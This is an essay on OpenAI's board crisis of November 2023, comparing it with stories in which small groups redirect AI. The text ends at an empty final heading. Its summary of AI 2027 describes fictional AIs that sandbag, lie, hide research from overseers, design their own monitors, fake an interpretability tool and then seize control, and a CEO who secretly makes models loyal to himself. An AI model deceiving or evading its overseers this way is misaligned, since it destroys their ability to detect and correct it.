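# The OpenAI board crisis of 2023 and stories in which a few people redirect AI

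## OpenAI's board and the five days of November 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. On Friday 17 November 2023, the directors of the nonprofit that controlled the company announced that they had dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the following Wednesday he had his job back, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him were leaving the board. The crisis came just before ChatGPT's first anniversary, when OpenAI was at the frontier, a term for the most capable AI models at a given date and the companies that make them.

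Much of what happened in private came out later through a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and was its main early funder, sued Altman and the company for abandoning the nonprofit's purpose, and *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in a federal court in Oakland in the spring of 2026. *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reported that jurors heard from several of the directors of 2023 and saw text messages that Altman had sent during the crisis. Musk lost because the jury found that he had sued too late (OPB, *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk*, 2026), so the verdict does not settle who was right in November 2023. But the exhibits and sworn testimony are better evidence on dates and wording than what reporters gathered from unnamed sources at the time.

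### A nonprofit in charge of a company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that is better than humans across the board, would benefit everyone. Donations did not cover the expensive staff and growing amounts of computing power ("compute") it needed to train and run AI models. *Non-profit motives*, a press article on the company's structure, cites OpenAI's own figure that only about $130 million of an original $1 billion pledge arrived.

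In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary, under its nonprofit, that could take investors' money. OpenAI maintains in *Our structure* that the nonprofit has always governed and controlled the for-profit side. Employees and outside investors held financial stakes in several legal entities below the nonprofit. OpenAI capped the returns on those stakes. Investors could make up to 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that went to the nonprofit. OpenAI later called this capped-profit structure "complex" when proposing to replace it.

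OpenAI's investors could not elect the directors or vote them out, as shareholders in an ordinary company can. The directors owed their duty to the mission. They also had the power to decide when OpenAI had achieved AGI, which mattered financially because Microsoft's licence covered only OpenAI's pre-AGI technology. A Fortune (2023) article on the investors' options after the firing quoted the view that they technically had little say in governance but had a great deal in practice, because they provided the capital.

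Employees also had money at stake. In November 2023 they were waiting for a tender offer, in which investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital would buy shares from OpenAI's staff, valuing OpenAI at about $86 billion.

### The six directors

The board of the nonprofit had six members when the crisis began. Musk's court complaint, which HackerNoon reprinted, lists all six.

| Director | Position in November 2023 | Signed the dismissal? | Seat on the board agreed afterwards? |
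|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive of OpenAI | No | No |
| Greg Brockman | President of OpenAI, chairman of the board | No | No |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist of OpenAI | Yes | No |
| Adam D'Angelo | Chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer website | Yes | Yes |
| Tasha McCauley | Technology entrepreneur | Yes | No |
| Helen Toner | Director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology | Yes | No |

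Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at OpenAI. The other three directors were independent and held no equity in the company, as the board noted in its announcement of the dismissal. They had no financial stake in whether OpenAI's value grew or collapsed.

The bylaws let a majority of the directors remove any other director in writing, without warning or a formal meeting. The board had six members in November 2023, so a majority was four. Altman and Brockman would hardly have voted against themselves, so all four of the other directors had to agree. Earlier that year the board also included the investor Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist Shivon Zilis and the former congressman Will Hurd, and the same four would have been one vote short of a majority of nine. All three resigned during 2023 for their own reasons, and nobody had replaced them by November.

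### What Microsoft was to OpenAI

Microsoft had no representative on the board, although no outside company mattered more to OpenAI. The day after the firing, Fortune (2023) put Microsoft's investment at $13 billion and reported that it had built OpenAI's technology into products across its range. Part of the investment took the form of computing credits. O'Brien (2023), reporting for the Associated Press, described Microsoft as the key partner that supplied OpenAI with money and computing power. SCL's *CMA seeks views on Microsoft’s partnership with OpenAI* records that Microsoft was OpenAI's exclusive provider of cloud services.

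Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), opened an inquiry into whether Microsoft had gained control of OpenAI. Joel Bamford, the CMA's head of mergers, said that Altman's dismissal and reinstatement had triggered it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) treats the nonprofit and its operating subsidiary as the two parties with which Microsoft had dealt. British merger law distinguishes between "material influence" over a company and actual control of it. The Independent's *Competition regulator will not investigate Microsoft partnership with OpenAI* reported that the CMA, which ruled in March 2025, concluded that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control. Microsoft agreed that it had material influence.

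### From Thursday 16 to Wednesday 22 November

The board decided to fire Altman on Thursday 16 November, though many accounts date the firing to the 17th, when it was announced. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, drew on the trial exhibits and testimony to report that Sutskever, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner all signed a document on the 16th that ended Altman's employment and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* also puts the vote on the 16th.

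Around noon in California on Friday 17 November, the directors told Altman on a video call that he was fired. Brockman chaired the board but had not known about the meeting, and Sutskever told him the news on another call soon afterwards. Within the hour, OpenAI (2023) announced publicly that the board had carried out a "deliberative review process" and concluded that Altman was "not consistently candid in his communications" with the directors. The directors gave no examples. Their reasons, and the memos from Sutskever behind them, came out in detail only later. They praised Murati at some length and wrote that they expected a "seamless transition".

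The directors removed Brockman from the board but announced that he would stay on as president and report to the new chief executive. He resigned the same day. SiliconANGLE's *AI coup* (2023), updated as the news came in, relayed a report of three more departures, including that of Jakub Pachocki, the director of research. Microsoft appeared to be as surprised as everyone else.

On Saturday the 18th the directors were already talking about taking Altman back. Investors, including Thrive Capital, were pressing for his return, and the press reported that the board had agreed in principle to resign and then let a deadline pass. It is hard to establish how close the two sides came, because the reports relied on people with an interest in the outcome. The trial exhibits support the general picture. In a message to Murati on the night of the 19th to the 20th, Altman asked why the directors had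 been "saying all weekend they wanted me back" if they were so sure of their decision. This is his account of their position, and he was negotiating when he gave it.

That same weekend, the directors held a call with the leaders of Anthropic, a rival AI company founded by former OpenAI staff, about merging the two companies under Anthropic's leadership. Press reports at the time said that the board made the approach and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, turned it down. Sutskever later testified that the call took place on the Saturday or Sunday and that he did not know which side had made contact first. He remembered that Anthropic was excited about the idea but raised practical obstacles, and that he himself opposed it. The talks were extremely brief and did not lead to a merger.

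On Sunday 19 November Altman and Brockman went to OpenAI's headquarters to negotiate, with Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as mediator. Murati, whom the board had appointed two days earlier, was now working for Altman's return. According to reports at the time, she planned to rehire him, but Field says the texts show that she had already done so and that D'Angelo knew. D'Angelo was meanwhile looking for a board that both sides could accept, but Altman wrote to Murati that he and Nadella had told D'Angelo his proposal "doesn't work" and that they needed to prepare a "plan b".

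In a statement that Sunday, the board stood by the dismissal and repeated that Altman's lack of transparency had kept it from supervising the company. Murati refused to sign it. She and Altman exchanged 78 text messages over fourteen hours, from early Sunday evening into Monday. When he asked whether things were going well or badly, she answered, "Directionally very bad." She told him that the directors did not want him in the meeting and that they wanted someone other than her in place as the new chief executive that night.

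The board chose Emmett Shear, a co-founder and former chief executive of the video-streaming company Twitch. At least two other technology executives had reportedly declined the job. Like most chronologies, *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* dates the end of Murati's term and the start of Shear's to Sunday the 19th. Field places the "very bad" exchange at about 2:30 on Monday morning, before Shear was appointed. The discrepancy may simply be due to the time zone of the timestamps, and the night of 19 to 20 November is a safe date for the change.

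By Monday 20 November, OpenAI had its third chief executive in four days. That day, Nadella announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI implosion provides high drama*, wrote that morning that the two men "now work for Microsoft", and this appeared to be true for about a day and a half. Nadella was also willing to hire any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them.

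Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed a letter to the board demanding that the directors resign and bring Altman back, and warning that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft. Murati signed first. One widely repeated tally from that Monday put the number of signatures at 745 out of about 770 employees, the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) put it at "over 90%", and Field's account from the trial gives more than 750. These figures are compatible if people went on signing after the first counts, and Field's is the one to use for the final total.

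Sutskever's signature on the staff letter mattered most. He had signed the dismissal on Thursday, but he signed the letter by Monday morning and publicly apologised for his part in the board's actions. Ortutay and O'Brien report that he explained on the witness stand that he wanted to keep the company from being destroyed. Early that morning Murati texted Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that they were "close to having the board resign", and when Scott asked whether it was for real this time, she pointed to Sutskever's signature. Three of the four directors who had made the decision still defended it, but Shear planned to investigate the firing and threatened to resign unless the board showed him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

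The two sides still had to agree on who would replace the directors. They had been trading names since the weekend, and Microsoft was involved. GeekWire reported on a text thread from that month, a trial exhibit, in which Altman discussed candidates with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. The two sides reached an agreement on Tuesday 21 November. Altman would return as chief executive. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, would chair a new board of three, with the economist Lawrence Summers and D'Angelo, the only one of the six original directors to keep a seat. Altman and Brockman gave up their seats for the time being, and Altman agreed to an internal investigation into his conduct.

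Accounts disagree about which day the crisis ended. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* dates the end of Shear's term to 21 November. In the complaint, Musk's lawyers date the forced resignation of the board's majority to the 22nd, and most histories date Altman's reinstatement to the same day. The difference probably arises because the news broke late on Tuesday in California, when it was already Wednesday in much of the world. The formalities took another week, and Fortune (2023) reported on 29 November that OpenAI had officially reinstated Altman and that Murati was chief technology officer again. Microsoft was to join the board as a non-voting observer.

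### The question the crisis raises

Fiction and forecasts about advanced AI often contain a scene like the events of that Thursday. A few people with the authority to decide meet in private and vote, and their decision speeds up, slows down or redirects the development of AI. We can call such a story a small-group plot. The OpenAI crisis looks like a real instance, since four people used their authority over a frontier AI company, and for some days nobody could be sure that the company would survive.

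The OpenAI vote also differs from those in the stories, which are usually about the technology. The directors voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive, and Toner wrote after stepping down from the board that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work" (quoted in Robison, 2023). But a decision and its reversal can both have effects that nobody intended. Did this decision by four people change what AI could do, and when, as such decisions do in fiction?

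## Stories in which a few people change the course of AI

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is probably the best-known story of recent years about a small group changing the course of AI. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. It describes month by month how AI might develop from 2025 to 2030. The story splits in October 2027, when a committee casts ten votes on whether a company should keep using an AI system that may be working against it. If the committee decides to continue, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. If it decides to slow down, humans, or at least a few of them, stay in control.

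### The evidence against Agent-4

OpenBrain, the company in the story, represents whichever American company is ahead. Its Chinese rival, DeepCent, is close behind because Chinese spies stole an earlier OpenBrain model in February 2027. By September OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of its newest system, Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human and thinks about 50 times as fast. OpenBrain makes a year's worth of progress in algorithms every week, and its human staff can barely follow the work.

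Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones OpenBrain tried to give it, which are written in a document called the Spec. But training mostly rewarded Agent-4 for succeeding at difficult tasks, and outside a narrow range of checkable claims, the training process could not distinguish honest answers from those that merely looked honest. The narrator tells readers this, while OpenBrain's staff have only clues.

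The web edition of *AI 2027*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, describes the clues in detail. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks. Noise should make a model worse, so the result suggests that Agent-4 has been sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on research that could expose it. Probes that monitor the model's internal activity, roughly as an EEG monitors a brain's, keep raising alarms about deception and AI takeover, sometimes while Agent-4 is working on something unrelated. The alignment team has also deliberately built misaligned models and found that their bad goals would survive training without anyone being able to tell.

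The deliberately built models show that OpenBrain would miss a scheming AI, but not that it has one. The probes are prone to false alarms, and nobody at OpenBrain can rule out that every alarm is false. Less worried colleagues add that Agent-4 could do little damage while Agent-3, the previous model, monitors it in a secure datacenter. Even so, the people who have to decide get more warning in the story than they might in reality. In their notes to the story, Kokotajlo and Lifland call it very plausible that nobody would catch an AI like this at all.

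The alignment researchers put their case in an internal memo. In a series of tense meetings, the safety team asks the company's leaders to shelve Agent-4, bring back Agent-3 and have it design a successor that humans can understand, even if it is less capable. The leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is only two months behind, so they keep using Agent-4.

### The leak, the committee and the vote

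In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the New York Times. Lifland, one of the authors, adds in the August 2026 podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (AXRP) that the whistleblower had quit after the company decided to keep going. After the leak, the company no longer controls the decision. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders demand a pause, and one in five Americans names AI as the country's most important problem.

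The White House already feared that the AI might be misaligned, that people would lose their jobs and that OpenBrain was becoming too powerful. It now expands its 2026 contract with OpenBrain to set up the Oversight Committee, on which company leaders and government officials manage the project together. This takes no new law because it only amends an existing contract. Kokotajlo and Lifland write that Congress and the courts do not stop OpenBrain because they are too slow, too divided or too deferential to the President, and know too little about what is going on.

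At this point the government considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive with someone it trusts, but it "backs off after intense employee protests". The episode, which takes up one sentence, recalls the letter that OpenAI's staff signed in November 2023. The AI Futures Project lists "experience at OpenAI" among the things that informed the scenario, but it does not connect this detail with the crisis. OpenAI's directors had already fired Altman when his staff revolted, whereas the fictional officials face protests first and drop the plan before trying to carry it out. Nobody in the story stages a comparable protest over Agent-4, whichever way the committee votes.

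The worried researchers then tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks, that the whole project depends on Agent-4, and that continuing to trust it carries a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that slowing down would give away America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably by military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. The chief executive pretends to be neutral and suggests a compromise in which Agent-4 gets some extra safety training and better monitoring while OpenBrain continues at almost full speed.

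Both sides could agree on how strong the evidence is and still vote differently, because they disagree about which mistake is worse. If Agent-4 is misaligned and the committee keeps it running, the mistake may be permanent, since Agent-4 will design the next model. If Agent-4 is harmless and the committee stops it, OpenBrain loses months and may lose its lead to a rival with the same alignment problem and less expertise to solve it.

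The committee votes 6–4 to continue using Agent-4 in the first ending and 6–4 to slow down and reassess in the second. Two members must switch sides to reverse the result, since one switch would only produce a tie. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fear of misalignment, but in the other branch the public is just as angry and the members have heard the same briefing. Kokotajlo and colleagues do not identify the two members or explain what changed their minds. The branch is therefore a pure counterfactual, in which events are the same until the vote and all later differences follow from two people's choices.

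### What follows a vote to continue

OpenBrain announces additional safety measures, but in practice it changes the Spec a little and briefly retrains Agent-4 with a new technique. These changes make the warning signs go away without solving the problem. The researchers who lost the debate can only hope they were wrong.

Agent-4 behaves more carefully from then on and works on its successor, Agent-5. OpenBrain wants Agent-5 to follow the Spec, but Agent-4 gives it the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4. About ten human alignment researchers, helped by copies of Agent-3, face 300,000 copies of Agent-4 working at 60 times human speed, and they cannot tell which research serves OpenBrain's purpose and which serves Agent-4's.

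OpenBrain starts using Agent-5 internally in November 2027. By now the committee's oversight is only a formality. Agent-5 has designed much of the system that monitors it, and it knows what evidence would make the committee stop, so that evidence never appears. It also builds a fake tool for reading AI models' thoughts, which gives correct results in every test but wrongly declares Agent-5 harmless. The committee is easier to deceive after its first vote, because its members have already concluded that things are probably fine and nothing bad has happened since. They are delighted and grant Agent-5 more autonomy.

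China, now three months behind and frightened by its own researchers' warnings about misalignment, offers large concessions in return for a treaty to pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that America should not stop while it is winning, and he agrees. December 2027 is probably the last month in which humans could have regained control. In 2028 Agent-5 spreads through the government and the economy, and both countries build zones full of robot factories. A peace treaty in 2029 replaces the American and Chinese AIs with a joint successor that secretly serves the goals of both earlier systems. In mid-2030 the successor releases biological weapons.

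The authors are less sure of the last step than the story suggests. Lifland told AXRP that he puts the chance of a misaligned AI killing all humans below 50%, and that many of his co-authors were close to 50% when they wrote the story.

### What follows a vote to slow down

The committee does not shut Agent-4 down at once, because the members who want to race are still powerful. OpenBrain first locks the shared memory of Agent-4's copies, so half a million of them now have to write to each other in English, which people and weaker models can read. Agent-4 has told many lies, and its copies have to invent new ones to cover up the old ones. The alignment team collects these lies and uses them to train a lie detector.

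OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, increasing its alignment expertise about fivefold. They isolate frozen versions of Agent-4 from one week ago, two weeks ago and so on, and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies can no longer coordinate their answers, and they contradict one another. The researchers learn that Agent-4 had mostly worked out how to read the inner workings of AI models and had hidden this so that it could align the next model to itself. This finally convinces OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down.

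The enlarged team replaces Agent-4 with Safer-1, which reasons in plain English that humans can check. Safer-1 speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. It is still misaligned, but people can see how. By January 2028 the team has used it to build Safer-2, which is transparent and aligned.

OpenBrain loses its lead by slowing down and regains it only with the government's help. The President invokes the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence. He shuts down the advanced projects of the five American companies trailing OpenBrain and has them sell it most of their compute. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks slow DeepCent's progress by 25%, and later by 40%. In February 2028, OpenBrain's newest model speeds up AI research 200-fold, while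 DeepCent's model speeds it up 150-fold.

The committee votes to slow down, but the slowdown is brief. The President consults the committee on whether to compromise with China or race all-out, and chooses to race. OpenBrain reaches superintelligence, an AI far better than the best humans at every mental task, in April 2028, rather than in December 2027 as in the other ending. Some of the alignment researchers then beg for more time but do not get it.

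The vote delays superintelligence by about four months. Seen from a few years later, the capabilities of the best AI systems follow much the same trajectory in both endings. The ten members change whose goals the AI has. Both endings are races, one with a short detour for safety, although many readers remember the branch as a choice between stopping and racing.

### What the committee has to work with

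The committee can choose to build a safer model without falling behind DeepCent because OpenBrain starts with a small lead of two months. The work uses up that lead, and the two companies end up level. If they had started level, the same vote would have put DeepCent ahead.

The committee also gains control of more compute than any company could assemble alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland admit that taking over rival companies' datacenters would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' chief executives resisted. In the story, the executives accept token payments and file no lawsuits, and in return they receive positions in the merged project. The committee grows to between five and ten technology executives and as many officials, including the President. He brings the powers of the state, including export controls, cyberattacks and, as a last resort, plans to bomb Chinese datacenters.

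The committee also has evidence. The researchers who wrote the memo brief it in person, and its members can order more tests, which settle the matter within weeks. Few people outside have comparable information. In early 2027, only about 200 OpenBrain researchers and executives and 50 officials, plus the Chinese spies among them, know what the newest model can do.

Finally, most of the committee's workforce is AI and cannot resign. In the spring of 2027 the government requires security clearances, and OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners and people sympathetic to AI safety. It loses little by doing so because AI already does so much of the work. In June, losing the human staff would still halve the pace of research, but by September they can hardly follow it. The protest that saves the chief executive in October comes from staff OpenBrain barely needs, and presumably works because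 a public revolt would be embarrassing. The committee does not need any engineers to agree to stay when it replaces Agent-4 with an older model.

Workers who cannot leave, such as the AIs at OpenBrain, can still deceive the people they work for. The AI Futures Project compares the AIs' relationship with the humans at OpenBrain to OpenBrain's relationship with its board. In both cases, those at the top have the right to decide but depend on those below them for nearly everything they know. OpenBrain's board has no part in the vote.

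### What the authors claim for the branch

AI 2027 draws on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play companies, governments and AI systems, and on feedback from more than 100 people. That is a lot of testing for a piece of fiction, and it makes the characters more likely to behave as real people might in their position. The testing can't show how likely anyone is to get into that position, because the organisers supply the lead, the evidence and the committee before the exercise starts.

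Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next. They then wrote the slowdown ending to show how humans might keep control from the same starting point. They call the scenario a forecast, not a recommendation, and do not endorse many of the choices in either ending, though they think slowing down is the better vote. They say the slowdown ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions and on "virtuous people winning power struggles". It also leaves the committee with more power than any government has ever had. The committee's members must eventually hand that power to democratic institutions or use it to end democracy, and Kokotajlo and colleagues consider both plausible.

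Lifland's account from August 2026 makes the happy ending look even less plausible. He told AXRP that the team tried for some time to write a version that would end well even if two or three months were not enough to solve alignment. Everything they came up with seemed unrealistic, mainly because of what other countries would have had to do. They kept two endings partly because a single one might have made them look more certain than they were. He said that they aimed to get the most important points right and that many of the specifics were bound to be unlikely.

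He also explained why a single decision matters so much in this kind of story. If AI improves very quickly, there may be a moment when one actor, or a few, could take over the world. Whatever came later would then have "flowed through this one choice about how to direct the future". In AI 2027 it takes nine months to get from an AI that can replace the best human programmers to superintelligence. Lifland, the author who specialised in that forecast, has a median estimate of two years for the same step, and gives about a one-in-five chance that it takes ten years or more. Over ten years governments can pass laws, rivals can catch up and a committee can correct a bad vote, so the branch is most convincing if progress is as fast as in the story.

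### Three other plots

The same group later published a story with even fewer characters, *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (Kastner, 2025). Kastner keeps OpenBrain and its timeline but assumes that developers can give AI the goals they want, while nobody can reliably check which goals an AI has. He concedes that these assumptions are in tension. He also assumes that the chief executive is power-hungry and that the company is far ahead of its rivals, because a single group could hardly act alone if others were close behind.

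In July 2027 the chief executive fears that the government will push him aside. He has access to a version of Agent-3 that refuses nothing and keeps no logs, and he asks it whether he could make the company's AIs secretly loyal to himself. In August he tells a few submissive employees that he is investigating spies and persuades them to give him the access he still lacks. Copies of Agent-3 then retrain the company's models on corrupted data. When the Oversight Committee arrives, it takes away his special access and starts deciding by vote. The committee has all the formal authority in this version, but it arrives too late, because Agent-4 is already loyal to him and passes that loyalty on to Agent-5. Kastner reports that his colleagues estimate a 2% to 20% chance that a chief executive becomes dictator in some such way, provided that AI does not take over first.

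The physicist Max Tegmark opens his book Life 3.0 (2017) with a story about the Omega Team, a secret group inside a technology company. The team builds Prometheus, an AI that is very good at designing better AI, and keeps it cut off from the internet. The team first makes money by having Prometheus do small online jobs, then sells films and inventions through companies that hide where they come from. Later it buys influence over news and politics until it effectively runs the world. Outsiders don't know there is a decision to oppose, so the Omegas avoid the pressure that OpenBrain faces after a memo leaks. Secrecy also keeps competitors from realising what they would have to copy.

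In James Cameron's film Terminator 2: Judgment Day (1991), the small group wants to stop AI altogether. Sarah Connor, her son and a reprogrammed machine from the future learn that an engineer, Miles Dyson, is doing the research that will lead to Skynet, an AI that starts a nuclear war. They persuade him to help them break into his company and destroy the research, along with the parts from the future that he based it on. They have no right to do this, but they know what will happen if they don't, and they are thorough. In the sequel, Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines (2003), the US Air Force has developed Skynet anyway, and the war is only delayed by a few years.

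### Five conditions

Comparing these plots gives five conditions that a small group must meet to change the course of AI as it intends.

The first is authority, the power to make the decision without having to persuade anyone else. It is usually formal authority, a right to decide granted by law, bylaws or a contract. The Oversight Committee gets its authority from a contract, and OpenAI's directors got theirs from the bylaws. Sarah Connor has no formal authority and uses explosives instead.

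A group also needs to learn enough about the technology and the likely consequences in time to choose the option that leads where it wants to go. Without good information, people may still change a great deal, but only by accident. The committee in the race ending disbelieves a memo that turns out to be right, and afterwards sees only what Agent-5 lets it see.

The decision also requires compliance. The people whose work it depends on must carry it out, and its opponents must lack the leverage to undo it. Fiction makes both conditions easy to meet. The Omegas are loyal to one another, the rival chief executives in AI 2027 sell their compute for token sums, and copies of a model do not sign letters of protest as OpenAI's employees did. When human employees in AI 2027 do object, over the chief executive, the government gives in.

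The decision must also affect which models a company trains, how it trains them or how much compute it uses. Locking Agent-4's memory and building Safer-1 do this directly, as does the corrupted data in Kastner's plot. Dismissing OpenBrain's chief executive would have done so only if his successor had then given different orders about Agent-4.

The last condition is that rivals do not replace what the group holds back. This fails most plainly when Skynet arrives a second time, because another organisation builds it after the heroes destroy everything the first company has. AI 2027 illustrates what preventing this can take. After a slowdown of a few weeks, OpenBrain regains its lead only after the President absorbs five American companies and sabotages a Chinese one.

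## What the board could decide and what it knew

OpenAI's directors had the authority to dismiss Sam Altman. Guest and Meaker (2023) recall in *Sam Altman's Second Coming Sparks New Fears of the AI Apocalypse* that he spent much of 2023 presenting the nonprofit's control as a safeguard against reckless AI development. "The board can fire me, I think that's important," he told Bloomberg in June. It is harder to establish whether the directors knew enough to use this power well, because most of the witnesses either changed sides during the crisis or have their own conduct to defend.

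### How four signatures were enough

The board's rules come from bylaws that took effect in January 2016 and are included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) with California's attorney general. Under these bylaws, the directors run the corporation as its board and are also its only "members", a position roughly like that of shareholders in a company. Only members can elect or remove directors or change the bylaws.

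Acting as members, four directors could remove the others in writing and without warning. The rule lets them do this "with or without cause", so they do not have to prove misconduct.

The same people face stricter rules when they act as a board, as they must to dismiss a chief executive. Every director must get at least 48 hours' notice of a special meeting, which would have given Altman and Brockman two days to organise against the other four directors. A decision without a meeting requires the written consent of all directors, so the four would have needed Altman's signature to dismiss him that way.

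The bylaws offer a way around both obstacles. Four of the six directors can sign as members to remove the other two. The four, now the whole board, can then dismiss the chief executive by unanimous written consent on the same day. The rules allow this, though the directors may not have taken these steps. It would explain why Brockman had to leave the board even though they wanted to keep him as president. The members had also changed the bylaws in at least one respect by then, since the 2016 text allows no more than seven directors and The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say* reports eight in 2019.

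Nobody outside the board could overrule it. The directors chose their own successors and colleagues, and The Economist concludes that the board was "answerable only to itself" throughout. Formally, the four directors had at least as much freedom to act as the Oversight Committee in *AI 2027*.

### Waiting for a majority

In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, his sworn testimony of 1 October 2025 in Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said that for "at least a year" he had considered proposing that the board remove Altman. He did not call this planning, because the removal had not been feasible. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam".

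Such a board resulted from what he called "a sequence of rapid departures". He could not remember who had left or why, but the resignations of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd that year had lowered the number of votes needed for a majority from five to four. The departures mattered even if those directors were not loyal to Altman, because none of them would have signed.

The majority might not have lasted. According to press reports, the directors had disagreed for months about whom to appoint to the empty seats. If they had added one director, four votes would still have been a majority of the seven-member board, but if they had added two, a majority would have required five.

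Helen Toner's seat was also at risk. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. He testified that he found this strange for an OpenAI director to do and "not far from obviously inappropriate". He and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board, and he supported the idea at least once.

Some observers have argued that removing Toner would have given Altman control of the board. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever held three of the board's six seats, so they would have needed D'Angelo's or McCauley's vote to remove her. Once she was gone, the three would have been a majority of five and could have filled the empty seats with people of their choice.

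The argument works only if Sutskever would have sided with Altman. If Toner had been removed, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley would still have had a majority on the board of five and could have dismissed Altman. Sutskever's vote would therefore have been decisive. The other directors had little reason to rely on it, since he had already supported removing one of them and in November went over to Altman's side within four days. The threat to Toner may help to explain why the directors acted in November and not later. It cannot explain why Sutskever wanted to remove Altman, because he had wanted to since long before her article.

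### Sutskever's memos

After Sutskever told the three independent directors what he thought of Altman, one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever responded with a 52-page memo. On the first page, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. Sutskever also wrote a similar memo about Brockman. The New Yorker later described about 70 pages of material, which may include more than the memo on Altman.

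He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, as a disappearing email, because he worried it would leak. He did not send it to Altman because he thought Altman would "find a way to make them disappear", meaning the discussions with the independent directors. He thought the right response was to dismiss Altman.

The lawyers questioned Sutskever about many of the memo's examples. According to the memo, Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki conflicting things about how the company would be run. Another example was from years earlier, when Dario Amodei, then still at OpenAI, wanted to run all its research and have Brockman fired, and Altman neither accepted nor rejected these conditions. The memo's other examples are that Altman subtly retaliated against Murati after she gave him critical feedback, and that he lied to her about what Jason Kwon, another executive, thought about the deployment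 safety board (DSB), which reviewed models before release. The alleged lie concerned GPT-4 Turbo, a newer version of the model behind ChatGPT.

Nearly all these examples are about how Altman treated his colleagues. The GPT-4 Turbo example directly concerns safety, but Sutskever had little first-hand knowledge of it. He testified that he did not know whether the model had gone through the safety board, and that he realised only in hindsight that he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the review.

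Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots came from Murati. She was also Sutskever's source for claims about how Altman had left Y Combinator, the startup investment firm he once ran, and how Brockman had left his previous employer. Sutskever did not check either claim. He did not speak to Kwon or to several other people named in the memo as witnesses. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He suggested in the memo that the directors talk to two other colleagues, but he did not know whether anyone had. He now thinks secondhand knowledge is "an invitation for further investigation".

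The lawyer who asked the questions represented OpenAI, which wanted the dismissal to look careless. Sutskever still held a financial interest in OpenAI and thought the company was probably paying his legal fees. He therefore had some reason to criticise the old board's methods and less reason to stand by his accusations. But he confirmed that he had believed the accusations when he wrote them, and he confirmed the memo again at the trial in 2026. The directors had a serious complaint from the company's chief scientist, supported by messages provided by a second senior executive, but they did not have the results of an investigation.

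### What Toner says the board was not told

Toner's account goes beyond the memos. According to Ortutay and O'Brien, she told the jury by video that Sutskever's approach was a starting point and that there was "no one single cause". The directors talked about "a pattern of behavior", which to her concerned Altman's honesty and candour and his resistance to board oversight.

Her best-known example is the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) quotes her saying she was "used to the board not being ... informed about things". *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026) reports that she found out from screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised that nobody had told her. In a 2024 podcast interview, she also said that Altman had not told the board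 he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

The complaint about safety processes matters most for a board that was supposed to protect humanity's interests. If the complaint is accurate, the directors could not tell how well OpenAI was checking its models, regardless of who ran the company. One outside tester of GPT-4 later recalled that before the model's release he took his worries to a director who had not yet tried the model.

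The bylaws gave every director the right to examine the corporation's books and records. The bylaws also protected directors who relied in good faith on what officers told them, as part-time directors mostly have to. Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and Sutskever saw McCauley at OpenAI's offices about as often as there were board meetings. The directors could have asked to see the safety reviews, but they had to know what to ask for, and Altman was the person best placed to tell them.

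Robertson and Lopatto note that Toner's account resembles Murati's testimony. The resemblance lends Toner's account some support, especially since Murati worked for Altman's return during the crisis and had no obvious reason to help the old board afterwards. But the two accounts are not fully independent, because Murati supplied most of the evidence the directors relied on. The ChatGPT example does not have this weakness, since Toner was describing what she herself had learned and how.

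### Altman's reply and the law firm's review

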